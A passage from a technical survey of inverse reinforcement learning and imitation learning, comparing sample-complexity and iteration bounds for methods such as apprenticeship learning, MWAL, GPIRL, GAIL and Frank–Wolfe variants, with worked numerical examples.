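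The set-up favoured the IRL learner in two ways. It could plan with the exact dynamics, which the clones did not use. Abbeel and Ng also scored it by the best policy its loop produced, and picking that policy in practice requires either the true reward or a person to inspect the candidates.

The driving experiment used even less data. Each of its five styles had a single demonstration of 1,200 samples, recorded at ten per second. Five of the 15 features described the car's lateral position, and ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. In every case the learned policy looked like the style it was meant to imitate. The careful driver and the learner both spent 60% of the time in the right lane, with collision rates of 0 and 0.0001. A driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars had a collision rate of 0.060, compared with 0.054 for the learner.

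With 15 features and one demonstration, Theorem 2 bounds the imitation gap at about 14 times the largest possible return, which is uninformative. The bound drops below the largest possible return at 192 demonstrations.

The driving results are weaker evidence about sample size than they seem. Abbeel and Ng compared the learned policies with averages from the same two minutes of driving they had used for training. This shows that the loop can match a given set of averages. It does not show how close those averages were to the driver's long-run behaviour, and Theorem 2 concerns that error.

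### Why the bounds are so much larger

Hoeffding's inequality must hold even for the most variable quantity in the allowed range, a fair coin toss between the two extremes, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. If a feature's scaled sum has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 1/25 as many demonstrations give the same accuracy.

In the theorem, each demonstration also counts as one observation, even though a two-minute drive past dozens of cars contains many separate encounters. Averaging over the encounters in one recording already removes much of the noise. This helps in tasks where similar situations recur, but it would help much less if the starting state determined everything that followed.

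The largest source of pessimism in both bounds is probably that they allow for the least favourable values of the unknown weights, however badly these fit the expert's actions. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show the effect in a driving simulator. Their single demonstration avoided collisions while changing lanes at random. They ranked three policies by the largest difference from the demonstration in any one feature. A safe policy that preferred the right lane came last, behind one that deliberately hit cars. The demonstrator had used all the lanes, so the safe policy differed most in its lane features, and the worst-case weights put all the weight on lanes.

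The alternative method uses the expert's actions to judge which reward weights are plausible. It samples many reward functions in proportion to how well they explain those actions and computes how much the learned policy would lose under each. It then reports a value that the loss stays below for 95% of the sampled reward functions, with a margin for sampling error. This method ranked the three driving policies correctly.

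Brown and Niekum also tested their bound on 200 random grids with eight features, evaluating policies from Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. With one demonstration, their bound averaged about 0.94. Syed and Schapire's formula gave 142.59, well above 20, the most any policy could lose. Brown and Niekum report that the older formula would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The formula as they print it gives about half that number, which hardly changes the comparison.

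Syed and Schapire's guarantee holds for every reward their assumptions allow, whereas Brown and Niekum's depends on a prior over rewards and on a model of how reliably the expert picks good actions. Brown and Niekum's bound held in 98% of the 200 grids. It was often too low when a demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time and the method overestimated the demonstrator's reliability.

The cap on the weights, by contrast, makes the theoretical figures look better than they are. An agent on Abbeel and Ng's grid can be in only one region at a time. If six regions are equally rewarding, each has a weight of 1/6, and the agent can earn at most a sixth of the nominal maximum. An error of a tenth of the nominal maximum is then at least 60% of what the expert earns. Coming within 10% of the attainable return requires an ε one-sixth as large and 36 times as many demonstrations, or about 500,000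 by Syed and Schapire's bound.

### The cost of high accuracy

Both feature bounds grow as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations. For a deterministic expert, behavioural cloning needs only twice as many. The feature-based methods have a slower rate because they use averages instead of individual actions.

*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) proves a lower bound on the number of demonstrations needed by a learner who observes only reward features. Its hard example has two states, one with a higher reward, and the expert spends only slightly more than half its time in the better one. The learner sees the states but not the actions, and has to work out which state the expert prefers, which is like finding out which way a coin is biased. If the split is 51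 to 49, it takes several thousand observations to be reasonably sure.

Their lower bound is of order W²H²/ε², where W is the maximum length of the weight vector and H = 1/(1 − γ). It holds even if the learner knows the dynamics perfectly, and their algorithm matches it up to logarithmic factors. Each sample here is the feature vector of one visited state and action, not a whole demonstration, so the count isn't directly comparable with m.

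Moulin and colleagues also show that the number of features need not appear in the upper bound, even with Euclidean distance, if the feature vectors have bounded length. The grid meets this condition because only one region feature is active at a time, so each feature vector has length 1 whether there are 64 regions or 64,000.

In large problems the slower rate hardly matters. In the grid example, with 16,384 cells and four actions, the log-loss bound for cloning a deterministic expert is about 180,000/α demonstrations, where α is the target error as a fraction of the largest return. Syed and Schapire's bound for 64 features is about 141/α². At α = 10%, the bounds are 1.8 million for cloning and 14,000 for Syed and Schapire's method. Cloning has the smaller bound only when α is below about 0.08%, where both bounds exceed 200 million. With a few dozen states, the crossover would occur at a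 much larger α. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also obtain faster rates for weighted-sum rewards by adding an entropy bonus to the learner's objective.

### When the features miss something

This assumes that some weighted sum of the features equals the true reward. Suppose the learner in the town records minutes but not stop signs. Both roads take the same time, so a policy that turns right at home matches the expert's 1.81 minutes exactly. But its return is −3.63, compared with the expert's −2.01, and more demonstrations would not change that.

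Syed and Schapire define the representation error ε_R as the largest difference in any state between the true reward and the best weighted sum of the features. An error of ε_R per step can accumulate to ε_R/(1 − γ) over an episode. This error can raise the estimate of one policy's return and lower the other's, so the guarantee weakens by 2ε_R/(1 − γ). Abbeel and Ng likewise state that the loss is at most proportional to the largest error.

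With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, as before, a representation error of 0.025 uses up half the allowed error, so the learner needs four times as many demonstrations, about 56,500 for 64 features. A representation error of 0.05 leaves no room for sampling error, so no number of demonstrations is enough for the guarantee.

The loss can be as large as the task permits. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, describe a row of five cells with rewards rising from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The learner can see only whether it is in the middle cell. Episodes start in each cell equally often, and the expert heads right and then alternates between the last two cells. A policy that heads left and alternates between the first two cells visits the middle cell exactly as often, so it matches the expert on the learner's only feature,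 but its return is the negative of the expert's.

They prove a bound on the performance gap with two terms. The first shrinks as the learner matches the visible features more closely. The second is the teaching risk multiplied by the greatest distance between any two policies' feature expectations. The teaching risk is the length of the part of the true weight vector that the learner cannot see. Demonstrations reduce only the first term. In the five-cell example, the middle cell has no reward, so the whole weight vector is invisible and the teaching risk is 1, its maximum.

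A less skilled demonstrator can even be the safer teacher here. If the demonstrator goes to the middle and then alternates between the third and fourth cells, the only other deterministic policy with the same average alternates between the second and third. A learner that confuses these two policies does less damage than one that confuses the two ends. Haug and colleagues' main remedy, however, is to give the learner missing features, for example by adding a sensor to a car. They choose the features that reduce the teaching risk most.

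Recent theory has relaxed other assumptions more readily than the assumption that the true reward belongs to the learner's class of rewards. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), for example, allows for an expert whose policy the learner cannot represent, but still requires this assumption about the reward.

A designer can reduce the risk by including more features, and Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of demonstrations grows logarithmically with the number of features. Even with a separate feature for each of the 16,384 cells in the grid, the bound rises only from 14,000 to about 24,000. But the weights are again capped, so with one feature per cell, the rewards of all the cells can add up to at most 1. A task that rewards a thousand cells equally can then give a reward of at most 0.001 in each. An error of a tenth of the nominal maximum would be far larger than the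 most the expert could earn.

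## Methods that build structure into the reward

A learner with one feature per grid cell can represent any reward, but it cannot use a demonstration in one cell to infer anything about the next. It learns faster with a few hand-picked features, provided the designer picked the right ones. The methods in this section allow a flexible reward but add an assumption about which states should have similar rewards or similar best actions, so that the learner can generalize from a few visited states to many unvisited ones.

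### Features built from simple rules

A weighted sum of features can fail to represent the true reward even when the learner measures everything the reward depends on. Suppose going fast is worth +1 to a driver on the open road and −1 near a police car, and going slowly is worth 0 in both places. A weighted sum of "fast" and "near police" adds the same amount for speed everywhere, so it cannot reward speed on the open road and penalize it near police. It needs a third feature, "fast and near police".

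*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, an algorithm that automatically builds features by combining yes-or-no measurements from a large collection. In each round, it adjusts the rewards of individual states to make the demonstrated actions optimal, then fits a regression tree to those rewards. The tree sorts states by a series of yes-or-no questions and assigns one reward to all states with the same answers. Each set of answers becomes a new feature.

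Levine and colleagues assume that a few combinations of measurements explain what the expert wants. If the tree sorts the states into ten groups, the learner has ten rewards to estimate, however many states there are. They add that the reward carries over to any new environment where the same measurements make sense.

FIRL was tested on a simulated highway. One expert, labelled "lawful", drove fast but did not speed in the right lane.

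| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Distance between feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, started from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |

Maximum margin planning uses a weighted sum of the supplied features, and MMPBoost extends it by constructing new ones. The version in the table had an advantage because it started from a single feature the testers knew was relevant. It matched the expert's average speed exactly, but its policy sometimes sped in the right lane, the one thing this expert avoided. Levine and colleagues suggest that MMPBoost failed to learn the rule because it compares only two paths at a time, the demonstrated path and the current best one, whereas FIRL uses the whole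 state space.

These figures compare methods on the same demonstrations, so they don't show how many demonstrations FIRL needs. FIRL also assumes that the expert never makes a mistake. If the expert does make one, the algorithm has to find a rule that makes the mistake optimal, and the tree fills with rules unrelated to the task. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a Bayesian method to search for the same kind of combined feature.

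### Rewards that vary smoothly

Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the tree with an assumption of smoothness. Their algorithm, GPIRL, treats the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Before any data, the covariance between the rewards of two states with features x and x′ is

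β · exp(−½ Σₖ Λₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²).

Here β sets the overall scale of the rewards. The relevance Λₖ sets how quickly the reward can change with feature k. If Λₖ is zero, feature k has no effect on the reward.

GPIRL estimates the feature relevances and the rewards at a sample of states together. It searches for values that make the expert's actions probable under a soft-optimal policy and that also form a simple function. It then interpolates to get the rewards of all other states. Because a soft-optimal expert sometimes takes a worse action, GPIRL can account for the expert's mistakes without a separate rule.

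The main test used a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. A cell's reward was positive if the cell was within three cells of one colour and two cells of another, negative if only the first condition held, and zero otherwise. Each demonstration lasted eight steps. Levine and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 4 to 128 and measured how much return the learned policy lost under the true reward.

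With 16 or more demonstrations, the rewards GPIRL learned led to policies as good as those from the true reward. Sixteen demonstrations can visit at most 128 of the 1,024 cells, so the learner had to infer the rewards of at least seven-eighths of the cells. The learned rewards also worked on new grids with the objects in different places. FIRL and a maximum-entropy method with a linear reward also improved with more data, but GPIRL remained better than both. When Levine and colleagues used 32 demonstrations and added up to ten irrelevant colours, GPIRL still did well.

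A highway test used between 2 and 64 demonstrations of 32 steps each. The driver went as fast as possible but avoided exceeding twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods on the training highway but much better on new highways, because the other methods had learned rewards that reproduced the driver's behaviour without capturing the reasons for it. On the training highway alone, the smoothness assumption would have seemed to reduce the number of demonstrations needed only slightly.

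Levine and colleagues chose these tasks because they are hard for linear rewards, and they expect a linear method to do about as well as GPIRL when a designer already has good features. Most of the demonstrations also came from the soft-optimal model that GPIRL assumes, which put FIRL at a disadvantage. In a smaller test with human drivers, GPIRL performed about as well as it did with the synthetic demonstrations, which partly addresses this concern.

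Smoothness works in the following case from the town. Suppose the learner knows that driving on earns −1 from the main road, which has no stop signs, and −3 from the side street, which has two. A lane with one stop sign then opens. No demonstration covers it, but the Gaussian process can estimate its reward from the number of signs. With β = Λ = 1, the correlation between the rewards of two roads is e^(−1/2) = 0.61 if they differ by one sign and e^(−2) = 0.14 if they differ by two. Each known reward gets a weight of 0.61/(1 + 0.14) = 0.53, so the estimate for the lane is −2.14. The true value is −2. If the main road closes, the learner will correctly prefer the lane to the side street.

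To see how the method can fail, suppose that speeding earns 1 per step, except within two car lengths of a police car, where it earns −10. The learner has the correct reward for speeding at three and four car lengths, which is 1. With the same settings, it estimates 1.10 at 3.5 car lengths, which is about right. At two car lengths it estimates 0.46 instead of −10, so it would speed right up to the police car.

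A Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation for each estimate. Here it is 0.17 at 3.5 car lengths and 0.74 at two, so there is some warning that the second estimate is less reliable. GPIRL plans with the best estimate and does not use the standard deviation, although Levine and colleagues suggest that a learner could use it to avoid uncertain states. The true reward is 14 standard deviations below the estimate because the smoothness assumption rules out such a sudden drop, so avoiding uncertain states would be of limited help here.

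More data can lead to the opposite mistake. If the learner knows that the rewards at one and four car lengths are −10 and 1, it estimates −0.68 at three and slows down unnecessarily. Levine and colleagues handle jumps in the reward by warping the features, which stretches the scale near a threshold and compresses it elsewhere. The learner can then represent a jump, but it still has to locate it from the demonstrations. If the expert speeds at four car lengths and slows down at one, the threshold could be anywhere in between.

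With FIRL and GPIRL, the designer no longer has to know which features matter or how they combine. Abbeel and Ng's earlier apprenticeship learning method already worked without demonstrations that spanned all states. Arora and Doshi acknowledge this in one part of their survey, but in another they contrast methods such as GPIRL with earlier apprenticeship learning, which they say required such demonstrations.

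### Pooling states that look alike

A learner can also need fewer demonstrations if it treats equivalent states as one. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to equivalent states, so the best action in one is also best in the other. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely states, it took about 4,600 samples to bring the chance that a given state is unseen below 1%. If the states fall into 100 groups of ten bisimilar states, about 460 samples bring the chance that a given group is unseen below 1%.

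In *Learning from Demonstration Using MDP Induced Metrics*, Melo and Lopes (2010) train a classifier to predict the expert's actions, using a bisimulation-style distance to decide which states are similar. They report that it generalises about as well as IRL with much less computation, and better than classifiers that ignore the dynamics. Arora and Doshi cite this paper when they credit bisimulation with reducing the number of demonstrations in Bayesian IRL, which weighs candidate rewards by how well they explain the expert's actions, as Brown and Niekum's method does. But Melo and Lopes's method is not Bayesian IRL, and the advantage they report over IRL is in computing time, so the claim about demonstrations needs other evidence.

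Using bisimulation for IRL is also circular, because whether two states are equivalent depends on their rewards, which the learner has not yet inferred. If it compares states by their dynamics alone, it will pool data from two streets with the same junctions even if only one has stop signs. It will then assign high confidence to its reward estimates for the second street after observing only the first.

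*Structured Apprenticeship Learning* (Boularias, Krömer and Peters, 2012) makes the weaker assumption that neighbouring states usually have the same best action. The designer supplies a graph that links such states. The algorithm scores each policy by its return plus a bonus λ for every linked pair of states in which it takes the same action, and gives the policy a probability proportional to the exponential of this score. It estimates λ from the demonstrations, so the bonus stays small if the expert's actions are largely unrelated to the graph.

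They trained the method on an optimal policy for a grid of 10 by 25 cells, where the reward was 1 for goal cells and −20 for bad cells. The learned weights were 1.2 and −18, and λ was 0.28. A cell whose action differs from those of all four neighbours therefore loses a bonus of 1.12, nearly as much as the learned reward for a goal cell, so the policy changes direction only where doing so clearly increases the reward.

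The test grids had faulty sensors. In up to half of the cells, the feature for bad ground had a false reading of up to 0.2, which the learned weight turned into a penalty of up to 3.6. With many faulty cells, a maximum-entropy learner without the graph spent most of its time avoiding safe ground, and the structured method earned far more reward. With few faulty cells, the structured method did slightly worse because it sometimes kept going straight where it should have turned. Training the structured method took 173 seconds, compared with 4 for the simpler method.

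In a second experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to grasp objects by their handles from six demonstrations on a single object. On new objects, the structured method gave high values mostly to points on the handles, while the alternatives also gave high values to other points. Both experiments are evidence that the method helps when features are noisy. Neither varied the number of demonstrations, so they don't show how much the graph reduces the number needed.

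### Ten demonstrations and many practice runs

Most of the methods above plan with known dynamics. In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) instead use a batch of trajectories from a baseline policy, which can act at random. They keep the reward as a weighted sum of features and assume that the expert's distribution over trajectories is as close as possible to the baseline's in relative entropy, while matching the demonstrated feature averages to within a margin.

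Under this assumption, a trajectory's probability is its baseline probability multiplied by exp(θ·f) and rescaled, where f contains the trajectory's discounted feature sums and θ the weights. If one trajectory's score θ·f is 2 higher than another's, its multiplier is e², or about 7.4, times as large. To estimate feature averages for a given θ, the learner reweights the trajectories it has already recorded. The dynamics contribute the same factor to a trajectory's old and new probabilities, so they cancel and the learner doesn't need to know them. The learner then adjusts θ until the averages match those of the demonstrations.

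This method needs fewer non-expert trajectories than the alternatives. In the racetrack and grid experiments, every IRL method received the same ten demonstrations, and only the number of additional, non-expert trajectories varied. Arora and Doshi instead write that the method uses fewer input trajectories, meaning demonstrations. The plots probably caused the confusion, since their horizontal axis is labeled "Number of trajectories in the demonstration".

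In the racetrack experiments, a classifier that copied the expert's action from the nearest demonstrated states needed about 100 demonstrations to reach optimal performance, while relative-entropy IRL came close with ten. Boularias and colleagues point out that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the IRL learner also had its own sampled trajectories. The experimenters also used the exact dynamics to compute the best policy for each learned reward, so the scores measure the quality of the reward but not the difficulty of planning with it.

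In the 50-by-50 grid, ten demonstrations and ten random trajectories were enough to learn a reward similar to the expert's. A maximum-entropy learner that estimated the dynamics from samples did not recover the goal's high reward. Its estimate of the dynamics was poor because every trajectory started in a random place.

The hardest task was a children's game in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. The reward had 290 features, and the learner had ten recordings of successful human attempts. After 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned policy caught the ball every time. However, the policy search started from seven other human movements, slightly altered so that the ball missed. The experiment therefore used 17 human recordings, and starting from the last seven removed most of the need for search.

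Reweighting fails when the baseline almost never behaves like the expert. If a task requires 20 correct choices in a row between two options, a random policy succeeds about once in a million attempts, so a batch of 1,000 trajectories will almost certainly contain no success to give more weight to.

### Neural-network rewards

Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced guided cost learning in 2016 in response to this problem. According to Arora and Doshi, it replaces the fixed baseline with a policy that the learner keeps improving under its current reward. New trajectories then come from the regions where that reward is high, and the estimate depends most on these trajectories. The method also replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, so the designer doesn't have to choose features.

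GAIL trains a network, yet it needed only about 200 recorded steps from four demonstrations on most of the simulated-robot tasks. One would expect a network to need more demonstrations than a regression tree or a short list of features, because it assumes far less, and Arora and Doshi describe deep networks as expressive given a large number of demonstrations.

The two statements concern different aims. Two hundred steps cannot determine a network's thousands of parameters, but imitation doesn't require this. The network only has to detect some difference between the learner's current behaviour and the expert's, and most of the data for that comes from the learner's own practice.

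Occupancy matching may contribute more to this saving than the network does. In Xu and colleagues' test with 20 states, it lost almost nothing with a single demonstration, even though it did not assume that similar states have similar rewards.

GAIL's low count also comes with the loss of a reusable reward. If GAIL succeeds completely, the learner and the expert behave identically, and the best the network can do is give every state and action the same score, which a planner could not use in a new environment. GPIRL's 16 demonstrations and GAIL's four are therefore not directly comparable, because GPIRL also had to produce a reward that worked on new grids.

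### Borrowing from earlier tasks

All the methods so far start from scratch with each expert. Multi-task IRL learns from several related tasks together to estimate how rewards vary between tasks. This gives it a prior, a probability distribution over possible rewards before it sees the new expert's demonstrations, which can reduce the number of demonstrations it needs. Meta-IRL has the same aim, and trains a model on many earlier tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few demonstrations.

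In the town, stop-sign weights of −0.01 and −1 fit the demonstrations equally well. Drivers elsewhere may have faced closer choices, such as whether to pass a stop sign to save half a minute. If they typically behaved as though passing a sign was as bad as an extra minute of driving, the learner can start from −1, which also leads it to the right choice in the traffic jam.

The number of demonstrations saved depends on how much experts differ. Suppose that drivers' weights vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that one demonstration measures a driver's weight with a standard error of 1. Sixteen demonstrations reduce that error to 0.25, so if both distributions are normal, knowing the mean and spread is as informative about a new driver's weight as 16 demonstrations from that driver.

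This prior makes an unusual driver's weight harder to estimate. If the weight is 1 away from the prior mean, then after 16 demonstrations the estimate has on average moved only halfway from the mean to the true weight, so it is still off by 0.5. Without the prior, the typical error would be 0.25. Estimating the prior from 20 earlier drivers with 16 demonstrations each also takes 320 demonstrations, which is worthwhile only if the prior is then used for many more drivers.

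### Pooling experts who want different things

*Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that shares data without estimating any reward. The data come from several experts who care about the same objectives, such as speed and safety, but weigh them differently. Each expert's policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

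Cloning each expert separately is safe but wasteful, because each dataset must cover all the states. Merging the datasets can be much worse. A policy cloned from both a fast driver and a careful driver may go fast in some places and slowly in others, which suits neither. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that in some problems, even with unlimited data, another policy beats the merged clone on every objective by at least 1/(3(1 − γ)), a third of the largest possible return.

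Their algorithm, MA-BC, first finds the states in which the data show two experts taking different actions. It removes these from the merged dataset and adds what remains to each expert's own data. It then trains one clone per expert. For deterministic experts, the error for a given expert is at most

C·S_c/(e(1 − γ)²N) + S_d/(e(1 − γ)²n),

where S_c is the number of states in which all experts agree, S_d is the number of remaining states, N is the size of the merged dataset and n is the size of that expert's own dataset. Both sizes count single pairs of a state and an action, not whole demonstrations. C measures how much more often this expert visits the shared states than the merged data do.

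Suppose ten experts with equal amounts of data act in the same 1,000 states and agree in all but 50. With γ = 0.9 and an allowed error of 1, a tenth of the largest possible return, separate cloning needs about 36,800 pairs per expert by this bound. If the experts visit the shared states equally often, so that C = 1, MA-BC needs about 5,300. If one expert spends its time in shared states that the other nine never visit, C is 10 for that expert and the saving disappears.

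MA-BC assumes that experts agree wherever their data do not conflict. If the careful driver's data do not include some junction, the algorithm will copy what the fast driver does there. The second term of the bound accounts for this risk and shrinks only as the careful driver's own dataset grows.

The saving thus depends on how often the experts agree. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem about the Pareto front, the set of all Pareto-optimal policies. It states that a chain of Pareto-optimal policies connects any two neighbours on the front, each differing from the previous one in a single state. But the chain can be long, and two experts from distant parts of the front may disagree in almost every state. MA-BC would then need nearly as much data from each expert as separate cloning does.

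## How many iterations the learning loop needs

A cloning method such as MA-BC trains each policy once, but the feature-based methods have to plan again for every new guess at the reward, because each guess has its own best policy. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, the planner was value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each of the 16,384 cells from the values of its neighbours. With a discount of 0.99, one sweep over the grid removes about 1% of the remaining error, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 460 sweeps, or some 120 million multiplications. Each IRL iteration requires this much computation.

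The bounds below again assume known dynamics, so an iteration costs computing time but no practice in the environment.

### Closing in on the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm represents each policy's feature expectations as a point with one coordinate per feature. Suppose a cleaning robot has two features, one for being in the kitchen and one for being in the living room, and γ = 0.9. Waiting in the corridor gives the point (0, 0). Going to the kitchen and staying there gives (8, 0), and going to the living room and staying there gives (0, 8). The points for all its other policies lie in the triangle formed by these three. The expert cleans the kitchen on three days out of four and the living room on the fourth, so its point is (6, 2).

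The learner can reach points between policies by mixing them, which means picking one policy at random at the start of each episode and keeping to it. In each iteration, the algorithm

1. sets the reward weights to the expert's point minus the current mixture's point,
2. finds the best policy under those weights, and
3. draws a line from the current mixture to the new policy and moves to the point on it closest to the expert.

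Starting from the corridor policy, the first four iterations are as follows.

| Iteration | Weights (kitchen, living room) | Best policy | New mixture | Distance to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0, 0) | 6.32 |
| 1 | (6, 2) | Kitchen | (6, 0) | 2.00 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | Living room | (5.04, 1.28) | 1.20 |
| 3 | (0.96, 0.72) | Kitchen | (5.59, 1.04) | 1.04 |
| 4 | (0.41, 0.96) | Living room | (5.28, 1.42) | 0.92 |

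Progress slows sharply after the second iteration. The first mixture waits in the corridor a quarter of the time, and the algorithm can reduce this share only by adding more of the other two policies. After four iterations the share is still 16%. If both rooms are equally valuable, with weights of 0.5, the expert's return is 4 and the learner's is 3.35.

Abbeel and Ng also describe a final step that searches for the best mixture of all the policies found so far. In this example, the search would return the right answer, 75% kitchen and 25% living room, after two iterations. Their max-margin version does this search in every iteration and would stop at that point. The projection version tests only the distance in the last column, so it would continue.

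### Where the bound comes from

Let t be the current distance to the expert and D the largest possible distance between two policies. The new policy earns at least as much as the expert under the current weights. Geometrically, it therefore lies level with the expert or beyond, as seen from the current mixture. The least helpful place for it is exactly level and as far to the side as possible. The mixture, the expert and the new policy then form a right-angled triangle with short sides t and D, and the distance from the expert to the long side is

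t · D/√(D² + t²).

This is the most that can remain after one iteration. Each of the k coordinates lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so D is at most √k/(1 − γ). (Abbeel and Ng's lemma on the shrinkage prints k/(1 − γ) for this length, which would make the final count k times larger. Their proof of the theorem uses the correct value.)

The distance shrinks more slowly as t falls. Abbeel and Ng use the slowest rate, at t = ε, for the whole run. Getting from D down to ε then takes about 2(D/ε)² · ln(D/ε) iterations, which is of order

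k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)).

With 64 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, D is 80 and an iteration near the end removes less than 0.01% of the remaining distance. The explicit count is about 56,000 iterations. The published formula, which omits the constant, gives about 41,000.

This count is so high largely because it applies the slowest rate to every iteration. Squaring and inverting the expression above shows that each iteration adds at least 1/D² to 1/t². After n iterations, t is at most D/√n, so k/((1 − γ)²ε²) iterations are enough. This bound has no logarithm, and it lowers the count from 56,000 to 6,400. Syed proves the same bound for a simpler variant that replaces the projection with a plain average of all the policies found so far, and so needs no search for the best mixture at the end.

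Both bounds are still far above the number of iterations the robot needed. For two features, even the smaller bound is 195 iterations to get from 6.32 to below 1, whereas the algorithm took four.

### A game between rewards and policies

Syed and Schapire reduce the dependence on k with the multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning (MWAL) algorithm. They treat the problem as a game between two players. The reward player picks feature weights that make the learner look as bad as possible relative to the expert, and the policy player responds with the best policy for those weights. They scale the weights and features as in their bound on demonstrations.

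All k weights start equal. After each round, the reward player multiplies the weight of feature i by β raised to the power

((1 − γ)(μᵢ − μᴱᵢ) + 2)/4,

where μᵢ is the new policy's expectation for that feature and μᴱᵢ is the expert's. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The base β is 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/T)), where T is the planned number of rounds. Since β is below 1, features on which the policy beat the expert lose weight to those on which it fell short. The output is an equal mixture of all T policies.

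In the robot example, the two rooms start with equal weights. Suppose the planner breaks ties in favour of the kitchen. The kitchen policy has 2 more than the expert on the first feature and 2 less on the second, so with T = 100 the living room gains about 1% in relative weight, enough to make it the better choice in the next round. The living-room policy differs from the expert by 6 on each feature in the opposite direction, so it takes three kitchen rounds to undo the shift. The policies therefore repeat in the order kitchen, living room, kitchen, kitchen, without ever using the corridor policy. The average over each complete cycle matches the expert exactly.

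The guarantee combines two facts. Each policy does at least as well as the expert under the weights of its own round. And the multiplicative update ensures that, averaged over the rounds, the reward player does almost as well as it would have with the best fixed weights. No fixed weights can therefore make the mixture look much worse than the expert, and the true weights are one such set. Starting from 1/k, a weight needs only about ln k successive multiplications by e to dominate the others, which is why the bound contains ln k instead of k:

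T ≥ 9 ln k/(2(ε′(1 − γ))²).

As in the bound on demonstrations, ε′ is a third of ε when planning is exact. With 64 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, T is about 16,800 iterations.

The update divides the feature differences by 4 to fit them into the range from 0 to 1, but the proof in Syed's dissertation appears to omit this factor when it converts back. Restoring it makes T 16 times as large. The table compares the bounds when the loop is allowed to contribute an error of 1/3 in each case.

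| Bound on iterations (γ = 0.9, loop error 1/3) | 64 features | 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, with the logarithm | 630,000 | 56 million |
| Projection, without the logarithm | 57,600 | 3.7 million |
| MWAL, as published | 16,800 | 33,700 |
| MWAL, with the factor of 4 restored | 270,000 | 540,000 |

MWAL's bound grows slowly with the number of features, k, but on the corrected figures it is the smaller bound only above roughly 440 features. Whether the claim that MWAL needs fewer iterations holds therefore depends on the size of the problem.

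Inexact planning also raises the number of iterations. If each policy falls short of the best one by up to 0.2 and each feature expectation is off by up to 0.1, these errors use up 0.4 of the allowed ε = 1. That reduces ε′ from 1/3 to 0.2, which raises the published bound from 16,800 to about 46,800.

### Thirty iterations in practice

Abbeel and Ng measured convergence on their 128-by-128 grid with 64 region features, giving the algorithm the expert's exact feature expectations to eliminate sampling error. They averaged results over 40 runs of 30 iterations each. The projection version converged slightly faster than the max-margin version. Their plot shows distances to the expert's feature expectations below 0.04, on a scale where each feature runs from 0 to 1.

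To guarantee 0.04 on this scale, the bound without the logarithm needs 40,000 iterations. Part of the discrepancy comes from the features. Since the regions do not overlap, the 64 feature expectations add up to 1/(1 − γ), so two policies can be at most √2/(1 − γ) apart instead of 8/(1 − γ). With this value of D, the bound drops to 1,250 iterations, regardless of the number of regions. The rest presumably arises because a real planner seldom returns the least helpful policy the geometry allows.

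The driving experiments also used 30 iterations, after which a person chose among the resulting policies. Choosing could become tedious with thousands of candidates, but Abbeel and Ng point out that k + 1 of them are always enough for k features, because any mixture of points in k dimensions is also a mixture of at most k + 1 of those points. With the 15 driving features, 16 policies are enough.

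### Removing bad policies from the mixture

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, show that the projection algorithm is a case of Frank and Wolfe's 1956 method for minimising a smooth convex function over a convex set. Each iteration finds a corner of the set where the function's linear approximation at the current point is lowest, then moves part of the way towards it. Here the function is half the squared distance to the expert's feature expectations, the set contains the feature expectations of all mixtures of policies, and its corners are feature expectations of deterministic policies. A grid with 16,384 cells and four actions has 4¹⁶³⁸⁴ deterministic policies, but a planner can find the best one for given weights without listing them.

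Standard results for Frank–Wolfe give the iteration bound without the logarithm and also explain the robot's slow progress. The method converges quickly when the target is well inside the set, but an expert who is optimal for some reward lies on the boundary, as (6, 2) does. The iterates then zigzag between the two nearby corners while the share of an early, bad policy shrinks slowly.

The remedy is an "away step". In each iteration, the algorithm also finds the worst policy already in the mixture and checks whether moving away from it would reduce the distance faster than moving towards a new one. This is the case in the robot's third iteration, where a step away from the corridor policy reduces that policy's share from 21% to 4% and the distance from 1.20 to 0.46. The ordinary step reduced the distance only to 1.04. An ordinary step in the fourth iteration then brings the distance to 0.23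 instead of 0.92.

With away steps, the number of iterations grows in proportion to log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². Zahavy and colleagues' bound works out at

16k/((1 − γ)²C²) · ln(d/ε),

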